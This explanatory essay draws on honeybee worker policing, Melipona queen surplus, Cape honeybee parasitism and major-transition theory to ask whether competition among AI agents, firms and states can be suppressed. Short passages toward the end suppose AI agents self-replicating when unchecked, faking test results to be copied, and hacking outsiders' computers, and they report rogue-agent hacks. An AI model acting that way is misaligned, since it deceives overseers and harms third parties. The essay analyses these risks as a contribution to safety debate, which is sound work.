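Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, measured the speed of removal by placing 92 worker-laid eggs in two colonies and counting them every 15 minutes. About 2.6 per cent of the remaining eggs disappeared each minute. At that rate, half are gone in 27 minutes and about 4 per cent are left after two hours. Other experiments found slower or faster removal, depending partly on the colony and perhaps on how many eggs the researchers introduced at once.

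Visscher also estimated how often workers lay in undisturbed colonies. He chose queens with an uncommon form of an enzyme, most of whose workers also had another form. For its first day, an egg contains only its mother's forms of the enzyme, so he could identify eggs that the queen could not have laid. Workers had laid about 2.75 per cent of the male eggs that had been in the hive for up to two hours, but only 0.29 per cent of those that had been there for up to 16 hours. Allowing for the eggs that workers had already eaten, he estimated that workers lay about 7 per cent of all male eggs, though his data fit anything from 4 to 14 per cent.

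Visscher calculated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of the workers, or about four in a colony of 40,000, could produce that many eggs. He described the result as a stalemate, in which a few workers keep laying and the others keep eating their eggs. If the others kept removing these eggs at the same rate until hatching, practically none would survive. Since a few do become adult males, workers must grow less selective about older eggs.

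Two findings count against the rival explanation that workers are only cleaning out eggs that would never hatch. Honeybees do not single out dead eggs that a queen has laid, and colonies without a queen usually raise many males from worker-laid eggs.

### Why so few workers try

Policing can also remove a worker's reason to lay eggs. A worker that puts effort into eggs has less for the colony's work. If her eggs survive, she gains sons, but if nestmates eat them, she has helped her relatives less without gaining any sons.

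Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, call the result enforced altruism. They use the term for the level of altruism that selection favours when there is coercion, and call the level it would favour without coercion voluntary altruism. To calculate the voluntary level, they suppose that laying workers do no other work. Each new layer has a chance of replacing an average male with her own son, but she also reduces the number of queens and males that the colony can raise. In a large colony, the gain and the loss balance when the share of workers that lay is

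(1 − r) / (1 + r)

where r is the average relatedness among workers. No worker would lay in a colony of clones. About 14 per cent would lay if the queen had mated once and 54 per cent if she had mated ten times. In real honeybee colonies with a queen, only 0.01 to 0.1 per cent do. Kinship by itself therefore leaves most of the honeybees' restraint unexplained.

In *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (2006), Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp to test whether policing, in which nestmates kill worker-laid eggs, explains how many workers lay eggs. Fewer workers laid eggs in species where policing was more effective. In colonies with a queen, workers were more likely to lay in species where they were more closely related. This makes sense if policing has a stronger influence than relatedness and close relatives police each other less.

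In colonies without a queen, where policing normally stops, the pattern reversed, and workers laid less in species where they were more closely related, as the theory of voluntary altruism predicts. About 40 per cent of honeybee workers laid eggs, at least 400 times the share in colonies with a queen. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of policing, because workers also give up less by laying once the queen is gone. The colony will soon die, and they have no more of her eggs to raise.

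In *When Resistance Is Useless* (2004), Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks call restraint that evolves in response to policing "acquiescence". Over many generations, selection favours workers that seldom lay in colonies where the attempt would probably fail, so a honeybee does not have to learn from losing her eggs. Some ants punish workers more directly. When a high-ranking *Dinoponera quadriceps* worker challenges the breeding female, low-ranking workers take turns holding the challenger down, sometimes for several days, and she loses her rank.

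The queenless colonies also show that acquiescence can disappear within a worker's lifetime. If AI agents held back from spreading themselves only because attempts usually failed, they might likewise stop holding back wherever attempts began to succeed. In bees, acquiescence can start to break down before policing ends. In *Worker policing persists in a hopelessly queenless honey bee colony (Apis mellifera)*, Châline, Martin and Ratnieks describe a colony that kept policing after it could no longer raise a new queen, even though 12.6 per cent of its workers had active ovaries.

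Queenless colonies are also inefficient. Their workers lay more eggs than the colony can raise and waste time fighting, so policing plausibly helps a colony compete with others. However, Ratnieks and Wenseleers list as an open question whether coercion helps species compete with other species. The honeybees' success is therefore weaker evidence against the accelerationists' claim about losing than it might seem.

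### Other reasons to police

Relatedness cannot be the only reason for policing, because hornet workers police one another even though their queens usually mate only once. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, argue that biologists had neglected a second reason, that laying workers can reduce the colony's output. In their survey of 50 species, relatedness had no apparent effect on how many males were workers' sons.

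A larger analysis by Wenseleers and Ratnieks, covering 90 species, did find an effect. Workers' sons made up 0.14 per cent of adult males in species where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to one another's, and 14 per cent where the reverse was true. The wasp *Dolichovespula saxonica* allows a more controlled comparison, because how many times queens mate varies within the species. Ratnieks and colleagues report that its workers police one another in colonies whose queen has mated several times but not in colonies whose queen has mated once.

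Relatedness predicts policing less well in other species. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* reports that workers of the ant *Camponotus floridanus* police only after their colonies have grown large, although relatedness stays the same. In the red honey ant, queens mate with two to four males, which should favour policing, but *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)* reports a colony in which workers were the mothers of 12 of 18 males. This may be because the ants live in large nests with only a few workers in each chamber, so a worker could lay eggs without others finding them.

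Policing and colony size may also reinforce each other. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* describes the hypothesis that colonies that waste less effort on conflict grow larger. In a larger colony, each worker has less chance of replacing the queen or dominating her nestmates by force, which makes conflict easier to control.

Ratnieks and Wenseleers find little evidence that coercion started insect societies, which probably began in families where the mother had one mate for life. Coercion may still have had a temporary role. *Eusociality through conflict dissolution* (González-Forero and Peña, 2021) presents a model in which mothers first make some of their offspring help against the offspring's own genetic interests. With this help, mothers evolve to lay more eggs, until each helper raises so many extra siblings that helping serves its interests too. The conflict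 then disappears, so no policing is needed. In the model, this happens only if helpers reduce how much laying more eggs lowers the survival of mothers or their young.

### Bees that determine their own caste

Workers also control which larvae become queens. Honeybee workers build a few large cells and supply the larvae inside with royal jelly. A larva in an ordinary cell gets too little food to become a queen. Only about one female larva in 10,000 becomes one, which is enough for the few swarms that leave to found new colonies each year.

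A larva would often gain from becoming a queen, since her own offspring would be closer relatives than a sister's. The colony needs workers, however, so it suffers if too many larvae do this. In an early model of the conflict, the share of female larvae that should become queens if nobody stopped them is

(1 − r_f) / (1 + r_m)

where r_f is a larva's relatedness to her sisters and r_m her relatedness to the colony's males. For honeybees this is (1 − 0.3) / (1 + 0.25), or 56 per cent.

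*Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, is close to a natural experiment in what happens when workers lack this control. Its workers fill a cell with food, the queen lays an egg on top, and the workers seal the cell until the adult emerges. Queens are no larger than workers, so each cell contains enough food for either. The workers therefore cannot force a larva to become a worker by underfeeding her, and her caste depends on her own development.

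Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2004), in *Tragedy of the commons in Melipona bees*, report that 5 to 16 per cent of female larvae in four species become queens. A colony needs only one or two new queens a year, to lead a swarm or replace a failing queen. The surplus queens cannot work or found colonies alone, and workers kill most of them or drive them out soon after they emerge.

The early model predicted even more queens, between 14 and 20 per cent depending on how many males were workers' sons. Ferreira, Alves and colleagues (2024), in *Toward greater realism in inclusive fitness models*, traced the difference to its assumption that losing a tenth of the new workers would reduce a colony's output by a tenth. In reality, many new workers only replace those that die, and a colony can grow and divide only if it has more than that. Let b be the number of cells that each worker fills per day, f the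 share of the queen's eggs that are female, w the share of her eggs that workers replace with their own, g the share of female larvae that become queens, and μ the workers' daily death rate. The workforce then grows at a daily rate of

b × f × (1 − w) × (1 − g) − μ

With average values for *Melipona*, colony growth stops when about 45 per cent of female larvae become queens. At 10 per cent, the colony grows, and so produces swarms, about a fifth more slowly than it would with no surplus queens. The new model includes this larger loss and predicts shares much closer to those observed.

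| | Female larvae that become queens |
|---|---|
| Early model, eight *Melipona* species | 18.5% |
| New model, same eight species | 10.0% |
| Observed, same eight species | 8.4% |
| Observed, 21 *Melipona* species | 9.7% |
| Observed, honeybees and stingless bees whose workers control caste | 0.07% |

The need to replace a queen that dies suddenly may not explain the surplus. Ferreira and colleagues point out that other stingless bees would have the same need, but they raise less than a hundredth as many queens.

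Kinship may reduce the surplus of queens somewhat. Wenseleers and Ratnieks found fewer queens in species where more males were workers' sons. Theory predicts this because the loss of workers then falls on closer relatives. Their evidence came from only four species, in which the share of queens ranged from 5.1 to 15.8 per cent. Ferreira and colleagues put the species at those two extremes at 7.8 and 11.2 per cent respectively, and consider their estimates too uncertain for comparisons between species.

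Killing surplus queens does little to deter larvae from becoming queens, because the killing comes after they have used the food and become unable to work. A worker cannot head a colony, so even a small chance of doing so as a queen can be worth taking. If workers kill queens indiscriminately, a new queen's chances are also no worse than any other queen's.

Killing can deter larvae from becoming queens if it falls mainly on cheats. In another stingless bee, *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, workers raise normal queens in large cells, but some larvae in small cells cheat by becoming dwarf queens. Dwarfs make up 86 per cent of the queens that emerge but head only 22 per cent of colonies, so a normal queen is about 20 times as likely as a dwarf to head a colony. A dwarf's prospects are so poor that only about 0.6 per cent of the larvae in small cells become dwarf queens.

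*Melipona* may have started out the same way. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that small queens were originally cheats and became so numerous that workers stopped building large cells for normal queens. If so, the cheats won permanently. The bees still survive as a genus of many species, so a higher-level unit can last even if it suppresses one kind of cheating badly.

### Workers that escape policing

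Workers can police eggs only if they can tell which ones the queen laid. In *Searching for the egg-marking signal in honeybees*, Martin, Châline and colleagues found no visible difference between queen-laid and worker-laid eggs under an electron microscope, and the cue workers use remained unknown. It is probably chemical, because some workers appear to escape policing by copying the queen's chemistry.

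In rare honeybee lineages that biologists call anarchistic, workers lay eggs successfully while a queen is present. According to *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control*, these workers make more of a compound found in the queen's pheromone and coat their eggs with queen-like substances, which presumably helps both the compound and the eggs pass as the queen's.

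This trick should be harder for common wasp workers. One hormone seems to control both a worker's fertility and the signals on her eggs, and it may also affect the signals on her body. A worker that made her eggs seem more like a queen's might therefore reveal to her nestmates that she was laying. Selection could in principle separate these traits, which might make cheating possible.

Workers of two Asian honeybee species avoid policing by laying eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. In bumblebee colonies, the queen does much of the policing, and workers sometimes kill her.

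The Cape honeybee of South Africa has caused the worst known breakdown of worker policing. More than 99 per cent of the eggs laid by workers of other honeybees contain one set of chromosomes and can develop only into males. More than 99 per cent of the eggs laid by Cape workers contain two sets and develop into females without fertilisation, according to *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees*. These daughters are nearly clones of their mother, so a Cape worker whose eggs survive policing can use them to replace the colony's workers as well as its males.

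Since 1990, Cape workers have invaded colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, *Apis mellifera scutellata*, on a large scale. They develop active ovaries, produce a queen-like scent and lay eggs that the host workers do not remove. The host colony loses its queen, the parasites gradually take over, and the colony dies. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* puts the losses at thousands of colonies a year across about 275,000 square kilometres.

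All the parasites in this area descend from a single worker. Her lineage destroys colonies but survives by moving to others, as a transmissible cancer survives by spreading to new hosts. The host colonies have some resistance, but their ordinary policing fails because workers seem to mistake the parasites' eggs for a queen's.

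## Whether suppression needs close kinship, and how often it succeeds

Honeybee colonies depend on policing today, but that doesn't show that policing created them. People who use biology to answer the futility claim tend to assume that it did. In *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Rönn attributes every major transition to selection for cooperation overcoming selection for selfishness. Some biologists think instead that the parts already had matching interests when they joined, so there was little competition to suppress. If they are right, we can learn less from the transitions about how to end competition among rivals than people who make this reply suppose.

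### Matching interests before suppression

In *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return* (2018), Boomsma and Gawne argue that an insect lineage has made a major transition only when its colonies have a caste of workers that never mate and so, unlike ordinary helpers, cannot leave to start their own families. They find this transition in ants, higher termites, the group of wasps that includes hornets, and the group of bees that includes honeybees and bumblebees. They argue that strict monogamy between the founding parents was necessary but not sufficient for the transition, and that a reduction in conflict was not necessary.

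The argument rests on a version of Hamilton's rule. Suppose a young female could raise c offspring of her own, or stay at home and raise b extra siblings. Staying passes on more of her genes if

b × r_sib > c × r_off

where r_sib is her relatedness to siblings and r_off her relatedness to offspring. If her parents mate only with each other, both are one half. (In bees, the relatedness of three quarters to sisters and one quarter to brothers averages out to one half.) The rule then reduces to b > c, so she needs to be only slightly better at raising siblings than at raising offspring.

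Monogamy greatly affects this threshold. If a bee's mother mates equally with two males, the bee's average relatedness to her siblings falls to three eighths, and the bee must raise a third more siblings than she would offspring to break even. If the mother mates equally with ten males, the bee must raise about 1.8 times as many.

A cell in a young body has a relatedness of 1 to both its sister cells and its own daughter cells, so the rule again reduces to b > c. Boomsma therefore treats lifelong monogamy as the colony's counterpart to the single-cell bottleneck. If b stays above c for many generations, selection can turn helpers into permanent workers without policing.

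### The evidence on monogamy

Biologists call a society eusocial if some of its members raise others' young instead of their own. The ant expert E. O. Wilson suggested that close kinship was a result of eusociality, not a cause. In his view, insects might have grouped together because nesting alone was too dangerous, and ended up among relatives because they had not moved far.

*Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality* (Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues, 2008) tested this idea with mating records from 267 species of bees, wasps and ants. It used a family tree of these species to estimate how their earliest social ancestors had mated. The records covered eight of the nine known origins of eusociality in this group. In all eight, females had most probably mated with a single male, and multiple mating evolved later. Queens with more than two effective mates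 occurred only in species whose workers had lost the ability to mate. Those workers could no longer leave to found families, so relatedness could fall without the colony breaking up.

*The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* (2015) objects that finding monogamy at all eight origins of eusociality is weaker evidence if nearly all the possible ancestors were monogamous anyway. If nine tenths of them were, all eight origins would fall among monogamous species 43 per cent of the time by chance. If only half were, the chance would be 0.4 per cent. In a related objection, Wilson pointed out in Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee* that the study lacked data on many lineages that never became eusocial. Charlie Cornwallis and colleagues made the missing comparison for birds in 2010 and found that cooperative breeding was associated with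 less promiscuous ancestors.

In mathematical models, too, monogamy helps eusociality evolve but is not always necessary. Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, re-examined a model in which monogamy had no consistent effect on worker sterility. When they added genes that make workers only partly sterile, they found that monogamy promotes sterility. In the model in *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* (2025), eusociality can evolve even if females mate two or three times, as long as colonies grow fast enough. At the growth rate the researchers observed in one paper wasp species, however, it could begin only if females mated once.

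In a 2024 model by Rees-Baylis, Pen and Kreider, mothers in promiscuous species turned offspring into helpers by underfeeding them. Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, replied that his hypothesis concerns only permanent worker castes, which the bees in the model never evolved. Less evidence supports this narrower hypothesis, because only three of the eight lineages in the 2008 study include species whose workers cannot mate.

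West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) found in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* that multicellular organisms whose cells must live together arose only where daughter cells stayed attached after division. Groups that form when separate cells gather, such as *Dictyostelium*, never made this transition, even though those cells can be very close relatives. High relatedness therefore does not seem to be enough. González-Forero and Peña suggest that staying together may also matter because it gives the parent power over its offspring, though this is speculation for cells.

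West and colleagues consider a major transition complete when a group's members cannot reproduce outside a group and conflict among them is negligible.

| Group | Members depend on the group to reproduce | Negligible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybees, leaf-cutter ants | Yes | Yes |
| *Melipona* bees | Yes | No |
| Social aphids | No | Yes |
| *Dictyostelium* | No | No |
| Birds and mammals that breed cooperatively | No | No |
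| Humans | No | No |

They conclude that repression of competition played only a limited role in transitions within a species. The benefit of further repression tends to level off, so selection often favours an intermediate amount, which leaves too much conflict for a transition. Their main exception is policing in bees, ants and wasps. In their account, monogamy first made workers permanent helpers, and multiple mating then favoured the policing that settled the remaining conflict over whose sons the colony raises.

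West and colleagues also deny that larger benefits can make up for lower relatedness. A large enough benefit can make it worthwhile to help a distant relative, but the two still have different interests in other matters, and a transition requires that almost no conflicts of interest remain between them.

### Conflicts that kinship did not settle

Andrew Bourke of the University of East Anglia replied to Boomsma in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (2023). He agrees that the first bodies had no conflict among their cells, because they were small clones, but argues that a family can have conflict even if the parents are monogamous. Bourke divides the path to a permanent worker caste into three decisions. The table gives the relatedness values for a species in which both sexes have two sets of chromosomes, such as a termite.

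| Decision | Options for the individual | Effect on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and help | Raise siblings (0.5) or offspring (0.5) | All potential helpers face the same choice, so they agree |
| Develop as a worker | Let a sister reproduce (0.25 to her offspring) or have offspring (0.5) | The queen is equally related to all the larvae, so she does not share the larva's preference for itself |
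| Give up the chance to replace the queen | Keep raising siblings (0.5) or have offspring (0.5) | If a worker takes over, the queen gets grandchildren (0.25) instead of offspring (0.5), and other workers get nieces and nephews (0.25) instead of siblings (0.5) |

Boomsma's argument deals with the first decision. The second puts a larva in conflict with the adults, who can often decide the outcome by controlling its food, as honeybee workers do. The third is harder to settle. The first colonies were small, so the queen was relatively likely to die early and a worker had few rivals to replace her. Bourke argues that selection would then have favoured workers that kept the ability to mate. In a clone, every value in the table would be 1 and none of these conflicts would arise.

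Boomsma avoids the third conflict by proposing that permanent castes evolved only in closed families, where no daughter could mate with an outsider and stay. Bourke doubts that the families were closed from the start. Females of many solitary bees and wasps mate while they are still using a nest, so a daughter could have mated without leaving. Bumblebee workers still have the organ that stores sperm, and few ant lineages have workers without ovaries. This suggests that workers lost their reproductive abilities one at a time and that families closed as a result.

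Bourke also questions whether b could have stayed above c for the many generations that Boomsma's account requires, since food, weather and predators change. If less conflict and larger colonies reinforced each other, b could have stayed high even in poor conditions. Policing and other controls could therefore have helped complete the transition even if they did not begin it.

Even the origin of multicellular bodies, which involved little conflict among their cells, depended on earlier suppression of conflict within cells. Bourke points out that the cells that formed the first bodies had already limited the spread of transposons and meiotic drivers, and had largely settled the conflict between nucleus and mitochondria. Clonal cells share evolutionary interests only if the genes inside each cell mostly do too.

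Boomsma and Bourke therefore disagree mainly about when suppression became important to insect colonies. Neither claims that policing turned unrelated competitors into a colony. Their shared position offers more hope of ending selection among copies of a single AI model, which start out alike, than among models from competing firms.

### Partners that are not kin

The eukaryotic cell is the best evidence that unrelated partners can complete a transition. Such partners have no genetic reason to sacrifice themselves for each other, but according to Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin's *The Major Evolutionary Transitions in Organismality*, they can cooperate stably if all of them reproduce more as a result.

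Shared reproduction can make such cooperation last, because harming the host benefits a microbe only if the microbe can also spread by another route. Suppose a microbe leaves 100 descendants, all in its host's offspring. A mutant that harms the host and reduces the host's offspring by a tenth leaves only 90. Now suppose that 50 of the 100 descendants come from infecting other hosts, and that the mutant's harmful behaviour doubles those 50. The mutant then leaves 45 descendants in the host's offspring and 100 in other hosts, or 145 in total.

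West and colleagues cite evidence that bacterial lineages tend to lose the ability to spread between hosts when they evolve from parasites into helpful partners. The microbes inside a host also need to be closely related to each other, though not to the host. Otherwise, those that help the host will lose out to those that only multiply.

Partners can also become unable to separate. A microbe in a small, isolated population may lose useful genes by chance, and the host may take over their functions. Hosts lose functions too. Some relatives of earthworms can no longer excrete their own waste and depend on bacteria to process it. This mutual dependence can develop without either partner enforcing it.

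Other hosts use rewards and punishments. Legumes give more resources to root bacteria that supply more nitrogen, and a species of squid expels bacteria that fail to glow. These sanctions can maintain cooperation even if the microbes are unrelated to one another. But legumes and squid take up new bacteria from their surroundings and can reproduce without them. West and colleagues suspect that sanctions may not suppress competition enough for a transition, though they say biologists lack a formal theory of what would.

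### Human societies as a test case

Most members of a large human society are unrelated and reproduce separately. Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues (2023), in *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, propose that human groups nevertheless began a transition and then turned away from it. They infer that between 700,000 and 40,000 years ago people came to live in egalitarian groups that limited competition for resources and mates.

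Some of the evidence comes from hunter-gatherers who still live this way. The anthropologist James Woodburn described "levelling mechanisms" that keep them equal. They press one another to share, penalise those who accumulate possessions, reject exclusive claims to land, and move away from anyone they quarrel with.

Christopher Boehm, another anthropologist, studied how such groups treat members who try to dominate the rest. In work from the 1990s, he argued that some members do want power, but the others keep the group equal by combining against them. They start with criticism and ridicule, then ignore the would-be leader's orders, and in extreme cases expel or kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the weaker members jointly dominate the strong.

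As in Frank's model, the members stay competitive under policing, so competition should return quickly if the policing weakens. Townsend and colleagues think this happened when people began to recognise private property. Stored food, fixed fishing sites and later farmland gave some people lasting advantages. Farmers also had more children than foragers, so farming and its property rules spread together.

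The variety of Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son, fell sharply in Africa, Asia and Europe between about 8,000 and 4,000 years ago. Genetic estimates put the effective number of breeding women at up to 17 times that of men. Competition between groups of male relatives, in which the losing male lines died out, could explain this decline. It would then reflect conflict between groups as well as within them.

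The earlier part of the story is less certain. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that traits such as empathy and early language leave little direct trace, so they rely heavily on comparisons with living apes and hunter-gatherers. People in the egalitarian groups also moved freely between camps. This movement limits bullying but makes the group a poor candidate for a unit that reproduces as a whole.

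Other researchers believe humans did undergo a major transition. *Multilevel Selection Theory and Major Evolutionary Transitions* (2007) considers it likely, and ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* calls human evolution a "full-fledged major transition" because hunter-gatherers are strongly egalitarian. But West and colleagues say humans fail both of their tests.

Much of this dispute is about definitions. The 2007 article says that a transition occurs when selection between groups dominates selection within them. By that standard, the two groups of ten in the earlier example would qualify without policing, even though their members could still live apart and cheats were gaining inside each group. West and colleagues' definition excludes such cases.

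Under either definition, human societies show that unrelated individuals can limit competition among themselves by agreement and enforcement, and that these limits can be reversed when storage or farming changes what people gain by competing. Agreement can also increase over time. González-Forero and Peña give the example of taxes, which began as forced labour but which many people in rich countries now pay largely voluntarily. They suggest that public benefits and changing personal ethics may have dissolved part of the conflict.

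### How often the transitions happened

The number of times a transition has occurred depends heavily on how strictly one defines it. The figures below cover only origins that biologists can identify today.

| Transition | Known independent origins |
|---|---|
| Eukaryotic cell | 1 |
| Bacterium to photosynthetic organelle | 2 |
| Multicellularity of any kind | Estimates from 13 to more than 25 |
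| Large multicellular organisms (animals, plants, fungi, red and brown algae) | At least 5 |
| Eusociality, broadly defined | About 34 |
| Permanent worker castes that never mate | 4 groups of insects |

The figure for eusociality is the total of the origins that Hughes and colleagues list, about 17 of which are in aphids. Ants and termites represent two of the 34 origins but more than four fifths of the eusocial species in the list. One origin among wasps and another among beetles each account for a single species. Someone who picked eusocial species at random would mostly find ants, and could easily be misled into thinking that eusociality usually leads to great success.

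Many species also seem to have had an opportunity for a transition but did not undergo one. González-Forero and Peña note that vast numbers of species have closely related family groups but are not eusocial. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* adds that many organisms have intermediate arrangements, and it is unclear whether these could ever lead to a complete transition. Many bacterial films, for example, break up and re-form with different members, so there is no lasting whole for selection to act on.

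The transitions were often far apart in time. Life is at least 3.5 billion years old, but the eukaryotic cell appeared about 2 billion years ago, large animals within about the last 600 million years, and ants and termites roughly 150 million years ago. Some steps can still be fast once conditions favour them. Snowflake yeast, for example, took over its laboratory populations within 60 days.

### What the survivors can prove

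Rönn divides the history of life into eight stages in a table, each with a selfish adaptation that threatened further progress and a cooperative one that overcame it. At the RNA stage, for example, short molecules copied themselves faster than longer ones that carried useful information, and membranes probably sheltered the longer ones. At the multicellular stage, cancer threatened bodies, and defences against it preserved them. The table leaves out the eukaryotic cell, the clearest transition involving unrelated partners. The last row lists a global arms race among countries and companies as the threat and has a question mark in place of the cooperative solution.

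Rönn warns against concluding from the table that a solution always turns up. He gives the example of the statistician Abraham Wald, who advised the Allies in the Second World War on where to add armour to bombers. The bombers that came back were damaged mostly in the wings and tail. Wald recommended armouring the places without holes, because planes hit there had not come back.

Rönn's own illustration is a universe of 10 billion sealed rooms, each with its own ecosystem. Suppose that in every generation one sixth of the surviving rooms produce a mutant that uses up all the resources and kills everything inside. After 126 generations, the expected number of living rooms is

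10,000,000,000 × (5/6)^126 ≈ 1

The inhabitants of the last room would look back on 126 safe generations. If they applied the standard rule of adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to that record, they would estimate the next generation's risk at 1 in 128, when it is still 1 in 6.

Rönn also cites Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Anders Sandberg and Eric Drexler, who estimated how probable the transitions leading to intelligent life were and concluded that humanity may be alone in the observable universe. They used the dates of the transitions, but the dates are weak evidence of how hard each step was, as the physicist Brandon Carter explained in 1983. Suppose planets stay habitable for 5 billion years and a step takes 50 billion years on average. About one planet in ten completes it in time, after an average of 2.46 billion years. If the step takes 50 trillion years on average, only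 one planet in 10,000 completes it in time, after an average of 2.5 billion years. Observers on a successful planet could hardly tell from the date which case they were in.

The dates are therefore consistent with the transitions being extremely improbable, but they do not show exactly how improbable. The estimate also covers the whole path to intelligence, including the origin of life, so it does not measure how often attempts to suppress competition fail.

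This bias affects some transitions more than others. If eukaryotic cells had never evolved, nobody would be here to ask the question, so their existence on Earth tells us almost nothing about how likely they were. But people would probably exist even if ants, termites or brown algae had never evolved. The repeated origins of eusociality and multicellularity are therefore better evidence that these steps are not extraordinarily rare, at least once complex cells exist. Even so, as Bourke points out, we would not see lineages that died out from overwhelming conflict.

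The survivors therefore show that suppression is possible, but we can't estimate how likely it is because fossils and living species don't show how many attempts failed. Rönn grants that life may be more stable than his hypothesis implies, because a destructive mutant is unlikely to kill every kind of organism in a diverse world. But the survival of life in general does not make any particular attempt at cooperation likely to succeed. He notes that in the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, freeriders can evolve in the groups that form during starvation and drive those groups to extinction.

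Laboratory experiments avoid part of this problem because researchers can count the failures. All ten yeast populations evolved clusters. Hammerschmidt and colleagues lost all 120 bacterial lines in their first trial and kept some going only after they added selection between lines. The success rate depended on conditions the experimenters chose. People who try to suppress competition among AIs would also choose many of the conditions, so the record of unguided evolution is a poor guide to their chances.

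## What would stand above competing AIs

Hammerschmidt and colleagues' bacterial lines lasted only once the researchers began replacing each failed line with a copy of a surviving one. In nature, a colony ruined by cheats leaves its food and nest sites to rival colonies nearby, whose offspring may take its place. Genomes, bodies and colonies all had such rivals. Over time, those that suppressed cheats poorly tended to lose to those that did it better, though the survival of *Melipona* suggests that this pressure can be weak.

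A firm might suppress competition among its AI agents, a state among its firms, and some kind of world order among states. Firms and states have rivals, but a world order would not.

### Firms and their agents

Suppose a software firm runs thousands of agents and makes more copies of the ones that finish the most tasks. An agent that fakes its test results looks productive, so the firm keeps copying it until customers notice the faults. A rival that detects such agents early will win those customers. Competition between the firms then favours honest agents, much as competition between colonies may favour policing.

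However, a body bears nearly all the harm its tumours do, while a firm may bear little of the harm its agents do. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computers, the stranger bears most of the loss unless a court, a regulator or the firm's customers make the firm pay. Competition gives the firm no reason to stop cheating that hurts only outsiders. It may even reward such cheating, as in Hendrycks's example of the firm that orders its agent not to get caught.

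Selection among a handful of leading AI firms would also be unreliable. In *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, the philosophers Hermida and Okasha (2025) point out that chance averages out in a large population but can matter a great deal in a small one. Suppose that badly controlled agents give a careless firm a 2 per cent chance of ruin each year and a careful firm a 1 per cent chance. Among a thousand firms of each kind, about 20 careless and 10 careful ones fail in the first year, and the gap widens over the following years. With only one firm of each kind, the careful one fails first about one time in three.

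Some restraint also puts a firm behind its rivals, which keep making progress while it pauses. In 2026 Anthropic paused part of its AI training after hacks by rogue agents, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports growing agreement in the American industry that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but also that no lab can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, even if all would prefer that everyone slowed down.

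*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a statement in which many lab employees asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. According to The Decoder, the signatories describe pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone, and say that tools for coordinating do not exist yet. Their published comments show that they disagree about many other things.

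### States and their firms

A state can end the dilemma among its own firms by imposing the same rule on all of them, because none then loses ground to a domestic rival. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all called for regulation within five weeks in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In the same period, the US government twice restricted or delayed access to the most advanced models.

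Competition between states may reward this sort of control. A government that lets its firms' AI systems operate unchecked risks its economy, its army and its own hold on power. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Beijing has little incentive to let autonomous machines threaten the party's rule. She also sees Chinese companies taking safety more seriously. Tencent, for example, published an 81-page report on its latest model that included outside evaluations of extreme risks.

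But a state can keep firm control of its machines and still do little for its people. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, an opinion essay from 2023, describes two hypothetical states run by AIs, in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One state devotes itself to satisfying its people's every desire. The other spends less on its people and more on acquiring resources and improving its technology. Over time the second state becomes more powerful. It might take over the first and eventually get rid of its own people.

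How quickly this happens depends on the rate of growth. Suppose each state reinvests whatever it does not spend on its people, and earns 5 per cent a year on what it reinvests. A state that spends a fifth of its resources on people grows by 4 per cent a year, while one that spends a fiftieth grows by 4.9 per cent. If they start at the same size, the state that spends less is twice as large after about 80 years. If AI raised the return to 50 per cent, this would take about 11 years.

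The example depends on the assumption that people no longer do much of the useful work. While they still do, a state that neglects them weakens itself, which is why the essay advises people to keep their economic relevance. The generous state could also fall behind without disappearing. It still grows by 4 per cent a year in these figures, and it loses everything only if the leaner state can conquer it or buy it out.

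The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the same distinction nearly twenty years earlier. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) separates types that run out of resources and die out from types whose share of the total keeps shrinking. He doubted that the second group could hold off more efficient competitors forever. Even if it could, he thought the outcome would be a disaster, because the competitors would use up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives.

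Bostrom also argued that a local power can control what evolves inside its borders, but that selection will then reappear one level up, among the powers. He made an exception for controls that maximise the power's total productivity, which covers only some kinds of restraint. A state that stops its firms from sabotaging one another becomes more productive, so competition with other states favours the policy. But slowing down research or supporting people who produce nothing makes a state less productive in the short run, so competition works against these policies.

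Bostrom expected that powers that foresaw defeat would abandon their more generous policies before any rival overtook them. The labs in the prisoner's dilemma already reason this way about slowing down.

### One world, no replacements

A power that governed the whole world could accept restraint that made it less productive, because it would have no rivals to exploit that weakness. But it would also lack the protection that selection between rival groups gives. In the Price equation, the term for this selection is zero when there is only one group.

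Suppose a world order has a 1 per cent chance of failing in each period, and that nobody can rebuild it once it fails. Its chance of lasting 100 periods is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

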